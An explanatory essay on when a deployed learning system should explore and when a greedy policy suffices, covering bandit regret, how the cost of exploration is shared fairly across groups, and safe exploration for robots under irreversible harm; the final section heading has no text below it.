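# Deciding whether a deployed learning system should explore, and when a greedy policy is enough

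## What exploration is and what has to be decided

In machine learning, exploration means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn more about it. Software that recommends treatments explores when it picks the drug with the lower estimated success rate to test that estimate. A lender's model explores when it approves an applicant with a high predicted risk of default. Such trials use only computer time in a simulator, but in deployment they put a patient, a borrower or a bystander at risk, and most of the benefit goes to people who come later.

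The main alternative to exploration is a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest current estimated reward and still updates its estimates from what it observes. It never gives anyone an option that looks worse, but it can settle on the wrong option and keep choosing it for as long as the system runs. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) say in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* that exploring sacrifices one individual's well-being for the possible benefit of others, and that refusing to explore can end in a "catastrophic failure to learn".

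### The bandit problem

Researchers study the simplest form of this conflict as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option chosen. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. Each option is called an arm, and it can be a drug, a loan decision, a price or an article to show. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the original application was the design of "ethical" medical trials, which were meant to yield useful data while keeping harm to the patients low. Each choice brings a reward, for instance 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The horizon, written T, is the number of decisions the system will be used for.

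Most deployed systems also have some information about the case before they choose an arm, such as a patient's vital signs or an applicant's credit history. This information is called the context. The best arm may depend on the context, so the system has to learn a rule that maps each context to an arm.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the arm that is in fact best. If m is the average reward of the best arm and mₜ the average reward of the arm chosen at decision t, then

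R(T) = Σ (m − mₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Theorists care most about how R(T) grows. Under linear regret, the average loss per decision stays constant, while under sublinear regret it falls towards zero. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that linear regret, though the textbook definition of failure, can be perfectly acceptable when the arms differ so little that the difference is hard to observe. Sublinear regret only describes the long run, so the first few hundred people may still bear large losses.

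The difficulty comes from missing outcomes for the options that weren't chosen. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the rejected ones would have. A parole board sees who reoffends among the people it releases, but has no such record for those it keeps in prison. By contrast, an investor who buys one stock each morning can see by evening how every other stock did too, so holding a stock teaches the investor nothing extra. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace the failure of greedy policies to these missing outcomes. If the reward of every option were revealed after each round, choosing the best-looking one would work. So before debating exploration, it is worth checking whether another source already provides the outcomes of the options the system passed over.

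Where it does not, each decision serves the current person and also determines what data the system will have for the next person.

### A greedy policy, and three rules that explore

A greedy policy is easy to confuse with a frozen model, but it keeps updating as data arrives. Hardt and Recht describe a procedure called explore-then-commit, which tries actions at random for a while, fits a model once, and then acts on that model for the rest of the horizon. The greedy version skips the random stage and refits before every decision. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a greedy policy as estimating a model from the data so far, then taking the action that is best under that model. Any system that retrains on its own results and acts on its top prediction is therefore running a greedy policy, whether or not anyone chose it.

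Such a system does learn, but it corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If its estimate for an arm is too high, it uses the arm, and the disappointing results lower the estimate. If the estimate is too low, it doesn't use the arm, so it gets no results from it that could correct the mistake. It will try that arm again only if its estimates for the other arms fall below its estimate for this one, or if results from other arms or other people carry information about it.

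*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives three reasons for operators to accept this. Exploration burdens current users to benefit future ones. It also needs engineering support and organisational buy-in that a purely exploiting system does not need. Finally, it may be impossible where users choose for themselves, since a platform cannot force anyone to try an unreviewed product.

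Three standard rules explore on purpose.

- Epsilon-greedy takes the greedy action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks an arm uniformly at random. The random picks take no account of the evidence, so an arm with a thousand poor results gets as many of them as an arm with five.
- An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds to each arm's average a margin that shrinks as the arm collects results, and picks the arm with the highest sum. An arm comes out on top either because it has done well or because the system has hardly tried it.
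- Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. Before each decision it draws one plausible rate per arm and picks the highest draw, so it uses each arm about as often as that arm is likely to be the best.

An example from Russo and colleagues shows how differently these rules behave on the same data. One arm has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, another has 400 in 1,000, and a third has 2 in 5. A greedy policy stays with the first arm more or less for ever. Epsilon-greedy splits its exploratory picks evenly among the arms, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A UCB rule with a horizon T of 10,000 and the margin in Slivkins's textbook, √(2 ln T / n) after n tries, would turn to the third arm at once.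 If that arm's true rate were 40%, the rule, though efficient, would give roughly 160 people a worse option before returning to the first arm.

### One example, worked through

Suppose two treatments succeed 60% and 50% of the time, nobody knows which is which, and 10,000 people will receive one or the other.

Epsilon-greedy with 10% random choices gives 5% of people the worse treatment even after the system has learned which is better, because half of the random choices land on the better one. In 10,000 people, that is 500 whose chance of success is lower by 0.1, an expected loss of 50 successes. This excludes losses during the learning phase. A system that starts out favouring the wrong treatment gives the better one to only about one person in twenty, so correcting the error can take hundreds of people and lose tens more successes.

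Suppose a greedy policy has the least possible warm-up data (observations of each arm collected before the policy starts), which is one result per treatment. It can begin in four ways.

| Better treatment's first result | Worse treatment's first result | Probability | What the greedy policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Uses the better treatment for good |
| Failure | Success | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Uses the worse treatment for good |
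| Failure | Failure | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Picks at random until one treatment succeeds, then keeps that one |
| Success | Success | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Goes back and forth for a time, then settles on either |

When the better treatment fails its one trial and the worse one succeeds, the better treatment's average is zero. The worse treatment's average can fall but never reach zero, because it includes a success. The policy therefore never tries the better treatment again. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) states this result as a general lemma. The expected loss from this start alone is 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000, or about 200 successes.

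The true figure is higher because the two tied starts can also lead to lock-in on the worse treatment. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, prove that with success-or-failure arms and random tie-breaking, a greedy policy always ends up on a single arm. If both treatments fail at first, the worse one has a 0.25/0.55 chance, about 45%, of producing the first success, which adds 0.09 to the probability of lock-in. If both succeed, the policy settles on the worse one less than half the time, which adds less than 0.15. The probability of settling on the worse treatment is therefore between 0.29 and 0.44, for an expected loss of roughly 290 to 440 successes.

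On these numbers, exploration loses fewer successes on average, but the losses are spread differently across runs. Epsilon-greedy loses close to 50 successes in every run, and it keeps losing them long after it is clear which treatment is better. With a constant ε, its regret grows linearly, as the greedy policy's does; Foster and Rakhlin get sublinear regret from it only by setting a smaller ε for longer horizons. The greedy policy loses almost nothing in most runs and about 1,000 successes in the rest. Its operator sees only one run, and nothing looks wrong in the records of a bad one, which show a treatment that works half the time and a single failed trial of the alternative.

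The probability of lock-in and the expected loss both depend on the arms' success rates. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) uses arms that succeed 90% and 10% of the time. For these arms, the same calculation gives a lock-in probability of at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and an expected loss of at least 80 successes over 10,000 people. A wider gap between the arms makes lock-in less likely but much more harmful when it happens. More warm-up data helps, though *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures still have a substantial probability even when the greedy policy starts with many samples.

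The horizon matters as much as the gap. Suppose the operator of the 60/50 system tests each treatment on 200 people and then gives everyone else the one that did better. The test loses 20 successes and picks the wrong treatment about 2% of the time, so the total expected loss over 10,000 people is about 40, far less than under the greedy policy. If only 400 people will ever need treatment, the test still loses 20 and nobody is left to benefit from it, while the greedy policy loses 18 at most. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that exploring rules incur losses throughout the horizon, while a greedy policy incurs heavy losses only in the runs that go wrong, so over a limited horizon a small chance of going wrong can be preferable.

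### The questions, in order

The arithmetic above counts every lost success equally and assumes that later gains can offset any loss. Neither assumption is always true, so the decision doesn't start with this arithmetic.

1. Can an exploratory action do irreversible harm, meaning damage after which the system or the person cannot return to the earlier state? If so, nothing learned can repair it, and the action is out whatever its value as information.
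2. May the operator expose these people to it? The answer turns on consent and on how uncertain the experts really are, and it differs between a drug trial and a news feed.
3. Who pays? Fifty lost successes spread thinly over a population are a different matter from fifty within one group, and the people who bear the cost may never see the benefit.
4. Would a greedy policy learn anyway? Sometimes the people who arrive differ enough from one another to keep every arm in use, and deliberate trials then add little.
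5. How will anyone notice failure? A greedy policy stuck on the worse arm produces no data that would reveal it, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, and someone has to arrange for it before launch.

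## Work out what exploration costs and who pays

The cost of exploration is the number of exploratory actions multiplied by the expected loss from each. The same action can cost some people more than others, so it is worth doing the sum group by group. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, write total regret as

R(T) = Σ Δ(g, a) × N(g, a), summed over every group g and arm a.

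Here N(g, a) is the expected number of times members of group g receive arm a, and Δ(g, a) is the average reward each of them loses compared with the best arm open to their group. Counting only deliberate trials in N gives the cost of exploration.

Suppose a new option needs 500 trials, each with an expected loss of 0.1 successes, for a total expected loss of 50. In a population of 10,000 people who each need one decision, this is 0.005 per person if the trials are spread evenly. If all the trials fall on a minority of 1,000 people, the expected loss is 0.05 per minority member and zero for everyone else.

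The forecast of 0.1 averages over the chance that the option is worse and the chance that it is better. Say there is a one-in-five chance that it is better by 0.1. If the trials show whether it is better, each later decision gains 0.02 successes on average, so it takes 2,500 later decisions to make up for the 50 successes the trials are expected to lose. With 9,500 people still to come, the expected gain is 190 successes.

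### Costs that the average hides

Rare severe harms need to be counted separately. Suppose the new option also causes a severe reaction in one person in 1,000. Over 500 trials that is half a case on average, which barely changes the total, but the chance of at least one case is 39%. The trials are also too few to rule the problem out. If 500 people took the option without a severe reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 57 cases among the next 9,500 people. So before launch the operator also needs to know the chance of at least one severe harm during the trials, and the highest rate of such harm that would still be plausible if none occurred.

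Regret is also measured over a fixed number of decisions, so it leaves out the successes lost when people stop coming because of how the system treated them. Suppose a customer would otherwise return 50 times, with a success rate of 0.6, and one bad experience in 100 drives a customer away. Each trial that goes badly then loses an expected 0.01 × 50 × 0.6 = 0.3 further successes, three times the direct loss in the earlier example. The operator bears this loss alone if a competitor serves the customers equally well, but the customers lose too if they give up on treatment or credit altogether. People who never took part in a trial may also hear of it and stop following the system's recommendations, and that loss grows with the number of users, however few trials there were.

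The engineering cost is closer to fixed, so it matters most for systems with a short horizon. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) adds that exploration may be unethical or even illegal in sensitive areas such as medical decisions. It also notes that when users choose for themselves, a platform can, at least in theory, induce them to explore, but only at a cost.

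### The present person and later people

Even when exploration brings a large total gain, some people may bear the losses while others benefit. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) raised this problem for autonomous experimentation, in which software runs experiments on users. They warned that companies were already trying such techniques on a massive scale, and that large populations depend on the infrastructure involved, including transport and healthcare. They also questioned whether some common safeguards would work against these systems. Their conference talk named three principles that the Belmont Report of 1979 had set out for research on human subjects in the United States: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising the risk to them) and justice (distributing the risk fairly).

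The ethical argument against exploration is that the system makes one person worse off for the sake of others, usually without asking. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe this as an externality, a side effect that future users impose on the current one. Kannan and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that knowingly assigns a patient the drug that seems worse to increase statistical certainty. They also mention parole, where exploring would mean releasing a prisoner who seems likely to commit a violent crime. In that case, the people harmed would be members of the public who have no part in the decision.

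The argument largely fails if the same person returns often enough to benefit. Suppose the trials all fall on the minority and the results apply only to them. If each member faces one decision, 500 decisions remain after the trials, and the expected gain is 0.01 per member against a loss of 0.05. If each faces ten, 9,500 remain, and the gain is 0.19 per member for the same loss. The members then bear the loss for their own later benefit. Someone who uses a music app every day is in this position, but a patient who needs one emergency operation is not. The argument also still holds for any harm severe enough to stop the person from returning.

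Even when the same people return, they may not share the burden of exploration. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies players who all face the same arms round after round. A "self-reliant" player learns only from their own results, and their regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. A "free rider" can watch the others, and their regret can stay below a fixed limit however many rounds they play. If the self-reliant player uses a standard UCB rule, the free rider can achieve this without seeing the rewards, by copying whichever arm the other player has used most. Copying can fail when the players' contexts differ, because the best arm for one may be wrong for another. The free rider then needs to know the others' contexts and results. Jung and colleagues measure how much of the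 burden a free rider can escape, but they don't define a fair share of it.

Giving everyone an equal chance of a trial is only as fair as the order of arrival, because a trial helps only the people who come after it, and people do not choose when they fall ill. If a lottery spreads 500 trials over all 10,000 arrivals, each person faces an expected loss of 0.005, which someone who did not know their place in the queue could reasonably accept for the expected gain. But the last results come in when nobody is left to use them. If the first 500 arrivals take every trial, the other 9,500 people can benefit, but those first 500 lose 0.1 each. Giving each of the first 2,000 arrivals a one-in-four chance of a trial is a compromise, with an expected loss of 0.025 each and 8,000 people left to benefit.

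A lottery also gives everyone the same chance of a trial, but people with a better alternative or less margin for error lose more from it. Even a fair lottery does not replace consent.

### How one group ends up exploring for everyone

A system can unintentionally concentrate its trials on one group because its estimates for that group are more uncertain. Suppose a lender's or a hospital's system keeps separate estimates for each group and uses the UCB margin from Slivkins's textbook with a horizon of 10,000. The new option has 2,000 results from the majority and 20 from the minority, and in both groups it trails an alternative whose performance is well known by 0.2. The margin is about 0.1 for the majority, too small to close the gap, so the majority gets no more trials. For the minority it is about 0.96. If the estimates hold steady, the system will run about 440 more trials, all on minority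 members.

A group can also end up doing the exploring because it loses less reward by doing so. In an example from Baek and Farias, group A can use arms 1 and 2, and group B can use arms 1 and 3. Arm 1 is the worst and arm 3 the best. Someone has to test arm 1, and group A loses less reward per test because arm 2 is worse than arm 3. The policy with the lowest total regret therefore gives all the testing to group A. Baek and Farias prove more generally that when groups have access to different arms, the group whose best available arm is worst gains nothing over learning alone under any policy that minimises long-run total regret.

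A standard UCB rule produces this result even though its formula has no term for groups. The upper estimate for arm 1 rises slowly while nobody tests it. It reaches the level of group A's alternative first, so a member of group A tests the arm, and the estimate falls before it reaches the level of group B's alternative. Baek and Farias simulated this with average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. After about 200 of 3,000 decisions, group B had almost stopped testing arm 1, while group A kept testing it.

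The two routes call for different remedies. If the results apply to everyone, the majority benefits from the minority's trials without contributing, and it could take a share of them. Nobody else can take the minority's place when the results apply only to its members, who are also the only ones who will use what is learned.

A larger population can even leave a group worse off than it would have been alone. To measure this, Raghavan and colleagues define "minority regret" as the part of total regret that falls on the minority. The "group externality" is minority regret when the algorithm serves the minority alone minus minority regret when it serves everyone, so it is negative if the majority's presence makes the minority worse off.

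Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that must learn which of two bridges is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but one minority driver in twenty can use either. When everyone uses the system, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so a UCB rule sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. When only the minority uses it, the system has more data on the bottom bridge, so the rule sends those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps if the bottom one is. They prove that no algorithm can come close to the better of these two results in every case, because it cannot tell the cases apart from the data in time.

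The harm in this example is small. Only one driver in 400 has a choice, and the bridges differ by 1/√T in average reward, so the expected loss is at most √T/400, or 2.5 successes among a million drivers. Baek and Farias reply that if the difference between the bridges stays fixed while the horizon grows, the majority's presence can only help in the long run. But their measure leaves out early losses, so the problem remains for systems with a limited horizon and nearly equal options.

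### Formal definitions of a fair share

Baek and Farias treat the division of exploration as a bargain between groups. Each group's starting point is the regret it would have if it learned alone, and its gain is the amount by which the shared system reduces that regret. The fair policy is the one that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains, or equivalently their product. This is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. He showed in 1950 that it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

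- No other division would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the units in which a party's gain is measured does not change the outcome.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome.

Under this rule, shifting some of the burden between two groups is an improvement if it raises one group's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. A division that leaves any group with no gain counts as unfair, no matter how low the total regret is.

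*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which applies bargaining to fairness between groups in machine learning, compares four other rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each group the same fraction of the most it could gain. An egalitarian solution gives each group the same absolute gain. An equal-loss solution leaves each group equally far short of its best possible result, and a Rawlsian solution makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

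To apply these rules to the example of 500 trials, suppose that the results are valid for everyone and that either group alone would also have needed 500 trials, since the number needed to measure a difference does not depend on the size of the group. Each group would lose 50 successes if it explored alone, but the two groups lose only 50 in total if they explore together.

| Division | Trials on the minority | Loss per minority member | Loss per majority member |
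|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each person | 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Nash bargain between the groups | 250 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Every trial on the minority | 500 | 0.05 | 0 |

The Nash solution splits the trials equally between the two groups, because they have the same starting point and the same possible gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and equal-loss solutions all give the same split here. The Rawlsian rule does too if it compares the groups' total losses, but it gives the first row if it compares losses per person.

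Under the Nash bargain, each minority member bears nine times as much regret as a majority member, because group size drops out of Baek and Farias's formula for long-run regret. The minority of 1,000 therefore bargains on equal terms with the majority of 9,000. An operator who wants to treat people equally should start from the first row, and use group bargaining only if there is a reason to treat the groups, rather than individuals, as the parties.

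Baek and Farias implement the Nash solution by modifying a UCB rule to track each group's share of the trials. When an arm merits a trial and the next person's group has taken less than its share, that person receives the arm. Otherwise, the person receives the arm with the best current estimate. The method requires the system to know every person's group.

Dividing the burden of exploration more fairly usually raises total regret, though sometimes by very little. Baek and Farias tested this on records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They split the patients into three racial groups and calculated long-run regret on a logarithmic scale.

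| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

The policy with the lowest total regret puts nine-tenths of the burden on group C and leaves it hardly better off than it would be alone. The Nash solution more than triples group C's gain and raises total regret by only 1%. These figures come from a fitted model over an unlimited horizon, so they do not predict a hospital's results in its first year.

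The loss can be much larger in other problems. In Baek and Farias's randomly generated problems with three groups, the Nash solution gave up a median of 7% of the total gain from sharing data. When one group could use every arm and each of the others could use only two, the median loss was 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty. An operator can estimate this loss in a simulation before choosing a rule.

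### The harm of not exploring

Not exploring also harms people, and the harm tends to fall on groups with little data. Suppose a system starts with 200 results for each of two treatments, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time. If one-tenth of the patients belong to a minority, about 180 of the results for each treatment come from the majority and 20 from the minority. If the system estimates success rates separately for each group, the chance that it initially ranks the worse treatment first is about 3% for the majority and about 26% for the minority. A greedy policy may never correct that mistake.

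Kannan and colleagues cite predictive policing, where software decides where to send officers and then learns only about crime in the places they visit. Other researchers have blamed a lack of exploration for unfairness in these systems, since an early error about a neighbourhood can perpetuate itself. The same can happen with an early error about a group of borrowers if a lender refuses them loans.

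The harms of not exploring are harder to see than the harms of a trial. Trial records show which patients received the apparently worse drug, but nobody can identify the patients who would have done better on a drug the system stopped using. Some people think deliberately imposing a loss is worse than failing to prevent one, and would therefore give the harms of a trial more weight. That distinction excuses an operator less than it excuses a bystander, because the operator chose the policy that produces the data.

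Whether exploration benefits the minority in the worked example depends on how often its members return. Suppose the results apply only to them. If each member faces ten decisions, a ban on exploration meant to protect them would spare each a loss of 0.05 but forgo an expected gain of 0.19, leaving them worse off. If each faces one decision, the ban would spare the same loss and forgo a gain of only 0.01. Exploring would then harm those who undergo the trials for the benefit of the few who come after them. When the results apply to everyone, the operator can avoid that choice by spreading the trials across the whole population, which reduces the minority's loss to 0.005 per person and still produces the same 500 results.

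## Robots and vehicles: rule out harm that cannot be undone

The calculations in the previous section don't work when a loss is permanent. A robot that drives off a ledge can't make up for the loss with later successes, and a pedestrian killed by a car doesn't benefit from what the car learned. Most of the theory behind exploration rules doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every mistake is recoverable.

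### What breaks when some states are traps

A robot's action changes where the robot is and what it can do next, whereas a choice in a bandit problem leaves later options unchanged. Researchers model the robot's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. A trap is a group of states with no way back to the others, such as the floor of a crater for a rover that cannot climb out.

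Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the wrong choice gives a regret of T − 1 over T steps, and choosing at random gives half that on average. Expected regret therefore grows linearly with T, however well the agent acts afterwards.

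The usual guarantees avoid this problem by assumption. Some require every state to be reachable from every other (ergodicity). Others assume the agent returns to the start after each episode, which is realistic in a simulator but not for a car in traffic. A third kind compares the agent only with the best it could have done from the states it actually reached, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because every action there is equally bad.

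Sublinear regret is also too weak a goal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that it lets an agent make any number of serious mistakes as long as the average regret per step falls to zero. Suppose a robot explores with probability 1/√t at its t-th decision. In a million decisions it explores about 2,000 times, or 0.2% of the total, and the share keeps falling. If one exploratory action in 1,000 is irreversible, the chance of at least one such failure is 86%, and it approaches certainty as the horizon grows. The operator has to keep the total chance of catastrophe small.

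With a constant exploration rate, failure comes much sooner. A robot that acts 10 times a second takes 36,000 actions an hour. If 1% of them are exploratory, it explores 360 times an hour. If one in 1,000 of those exploratory actions does irreversible harm, the robot will cause an average of 0.36 such failures an hour. It has a 30% chance of failing in its first hour and a 94% chance of failing within an eight-hour shift. Exploring a tenth as often only increases the average time to failure from about 3 hours to 28.

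Keeping failures to one in 10,000 hours at the original rate of exploration would require a risk of one in 3.6 million per exploratory action. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours of exploration without a failure. A fleet could log those hours quickly, but it would have to take the risk that the test is meant to rule out. So the knowledge used to exclude dangerous actions has to come from a source other than trying them.

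### Why a guarantee of finding the best policy leads into traps

A better exploration rule does not solve the problem if the agent must also be certain of finding the best policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for agents whose expected reward is guaranteed to converge to the best achievable from their current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. If the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction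 would have lost most of its other abilities too.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. If it gave up on one, there would be a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent tries that sequence again. An agent that never tried again would fall short of the optimum there, which contradicts its guarantee. Now suppose the agent keeps getting chances to take a course of action that destroys it with probability at least ε. It will take that course repeatedly, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

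The theorem gives no time scale, so it doesn't imply that a particular robot will fail within its working life. It also doesn't apply to a warehouse robot whose designers know the floor plan and don't need a guarantee for every conceivable world. For other designers, it shows that this guarantee is the one to give up.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. An agent that weighs these possibilities by their probability, and discounts future rewards by 10% a step, benefits from testing the second action at the start. If a test at step 100 still yields nothing, the chance that the action will ever yield a reward has dropped to 1 in 103. Another test is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the first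 action, so the agent stops testing. It accepts a 1% chance of missing a permanent gain, which seems sensible if the untested action might instead be fatal.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption that every mistake is reversible and impose reversibility as a constraint. The robot has a home state and a probability distribution over how the world might work. It explores until a recall at a random time, then follows a return policy. Its exploration is δ-safe if a single return policy exists such that

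P(the robot gets home after the recall) ≥ δ,

where the probability also averages over the robot's uncertainty about the world. For a helicopter learning to fly, this means that it can land safely with probability δ whenever the experimenters end the session.

Simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of forbidden states is not enough, because safety can also depend on how often the robot visits a state. Requiring that a way back exists is not enough either, because the robot may not know which way to take. For example, the way back might be through the left door in half of the possible worlds and through the right door in the other half.

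Planning for the average of the possible worlds also fails. For example, a gate might either always open or never open, with equal probability. In the average world, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get through eventually. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check. They plan in the average world but subtract a penalty wherever the outcome of a move is uncertain. Any policy that passes this test is δ-safe, but the test rejects some safe policies. In one of their examples, the test overstates the probability of failure by a factor of two.

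A test of the method simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter steep craters but not get out. Each run lasted 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
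| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no limit soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as it did. Safety and learning therefore need not conflict where traps are common. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the average world did as badly as the one with no limit.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the robot's initial beliefs are, and the evidence for it comes entirely from simulation. It also allows up to a 2% chance of getting stuck on each mission, and a robot that ran the full risk on 50 separate missions would have a 64% chance of getting stuck at least once. "Home" describes only the robot, so one that injures someone and then returns to its dock still satisfies the constraint, unless the designers have included the condition of the people around it in the state.

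### Safe-set exploration

Another family of methods replaces beliefs about the whole world with two pieces of knowledge: a few states that are certainly safe, and a limit on how fast safety can change from one state to the next. The idea began in bandit-like problems, where a system can jump straight to any option it has certified as safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extended it to robots, which have to pass through other states to reach a new one. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents a faster version, which works as follows.

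1. Engineers supply the safe starting states and a threshold h. Every state the robot enters must have a safety score of at least h. On Mars, the score falls as the slope gets steeper.
2. The robot takes noisy measurements of the score wherever it goes. For each state with measurements nearby, it computes an estimate and a margin of error. The estimate minus the margin is the pessimistic bound.
3. It extends this bound to neighbouring states. Let L be the most that the score can change per unit of distance. If a certified state has a pessimistic bound of l, a state at distance d must score at least l − L × d, and it passes if this is no lower than h.
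4. The robot certifies a passing state only if it can get there from the states already certified, and get back again through states that also pass.
5. Some certified states border on states that might be safe but have not passed. The robot travels to the one with the widest margin of error, keeping to certified states on the way, and takes new measurements there.
6. Once the margins are small enough, it stops expanding and looks for reward inside the certified set.

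Suppose h is 0, the pessimistic bound at the edge of the certified set is 0.20, and L is 0.08 per grid cell. A state two cells away scores at least 0.04 and passes. A state three cells away might score −0.04, so the robot doesn't enter it until it has taken a closer measurement. The safety guarantee fails if L is too low. If the score can really change by 0.12 per cell, the state two cells away may also score −0.04, but the robot will still certify it as safe and enter it.

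Murali and colleagues prove that, with a probability the engineers choose (95% in their experiments), the robot never enters an unsafe state. This limits the total risk, which is necessary when harm can't be undone. The proof assumes a finite grid, moves with known effects, a known L and states whose safety doesn't change. The last assumption roughly holds on a rocky slope but not on a street, where a child stepping out from behind a van can make a safe spot unsafe within a second.

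Their main advance is in computing time. Earlier methods estimate safety with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while the new method takes constant time per measurement. In a simulation on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, where one-sixth of the cells were too steep, it used 0.79 seconds of computing time to finish exploring, compared with 10.73 for an earlier method, SNO-MDP. It entered no unsafe states and SNO-MDP entered one, too small a difference to show that either is safer. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states compared with 674, but a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so that comparison needs correcting before anyone relies on it. The new method also needs more exploration steps, and on a physical robot the added time and wear may outweigh the saving in computation.

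### Starting from a cautious policy

For a fast robot with many moving parts, a map of certified states quickly becomes too large to compute. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) instead start from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. This "policy prior" performs modestly but limits unsafe behavior, and the robot falls back on it whenever exploration becomes too risky.

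Before each action, the robot adds the cost it has incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then hands control to the cautious policy. If the total is below a fixed budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, for example, the robot would take an action with a forecast of 2.5 but not one with a forecast of 3.4. Between episodes it refines its model of the world, so the forecasts become less pessimistic and the cautious policy takes over less often.

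Wendl and colleagues tested this on a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, the car was earning about twice the cautious policy's reward by the end, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. In simulation, they trained cautious policies under deliberately wrong physics, then continued learning under the correct physics. The method stayed within its cost limit on all five tasks.

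This is the strongest evidence here that a physical machine can explore within a limit, but the limit applies to expected cost. If a catastrophe counts as a cost of 1,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of it adds only 1 to the expected cost, and the method may accept it. The proof also assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's errors stay within its stated margins. The experimenters return the car to a starting position after every episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limiting the probability of entering particular states as open problems, and an operator who fears a single fatal collision needs solutions to both.

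### Simulation, a fixed policy or a human

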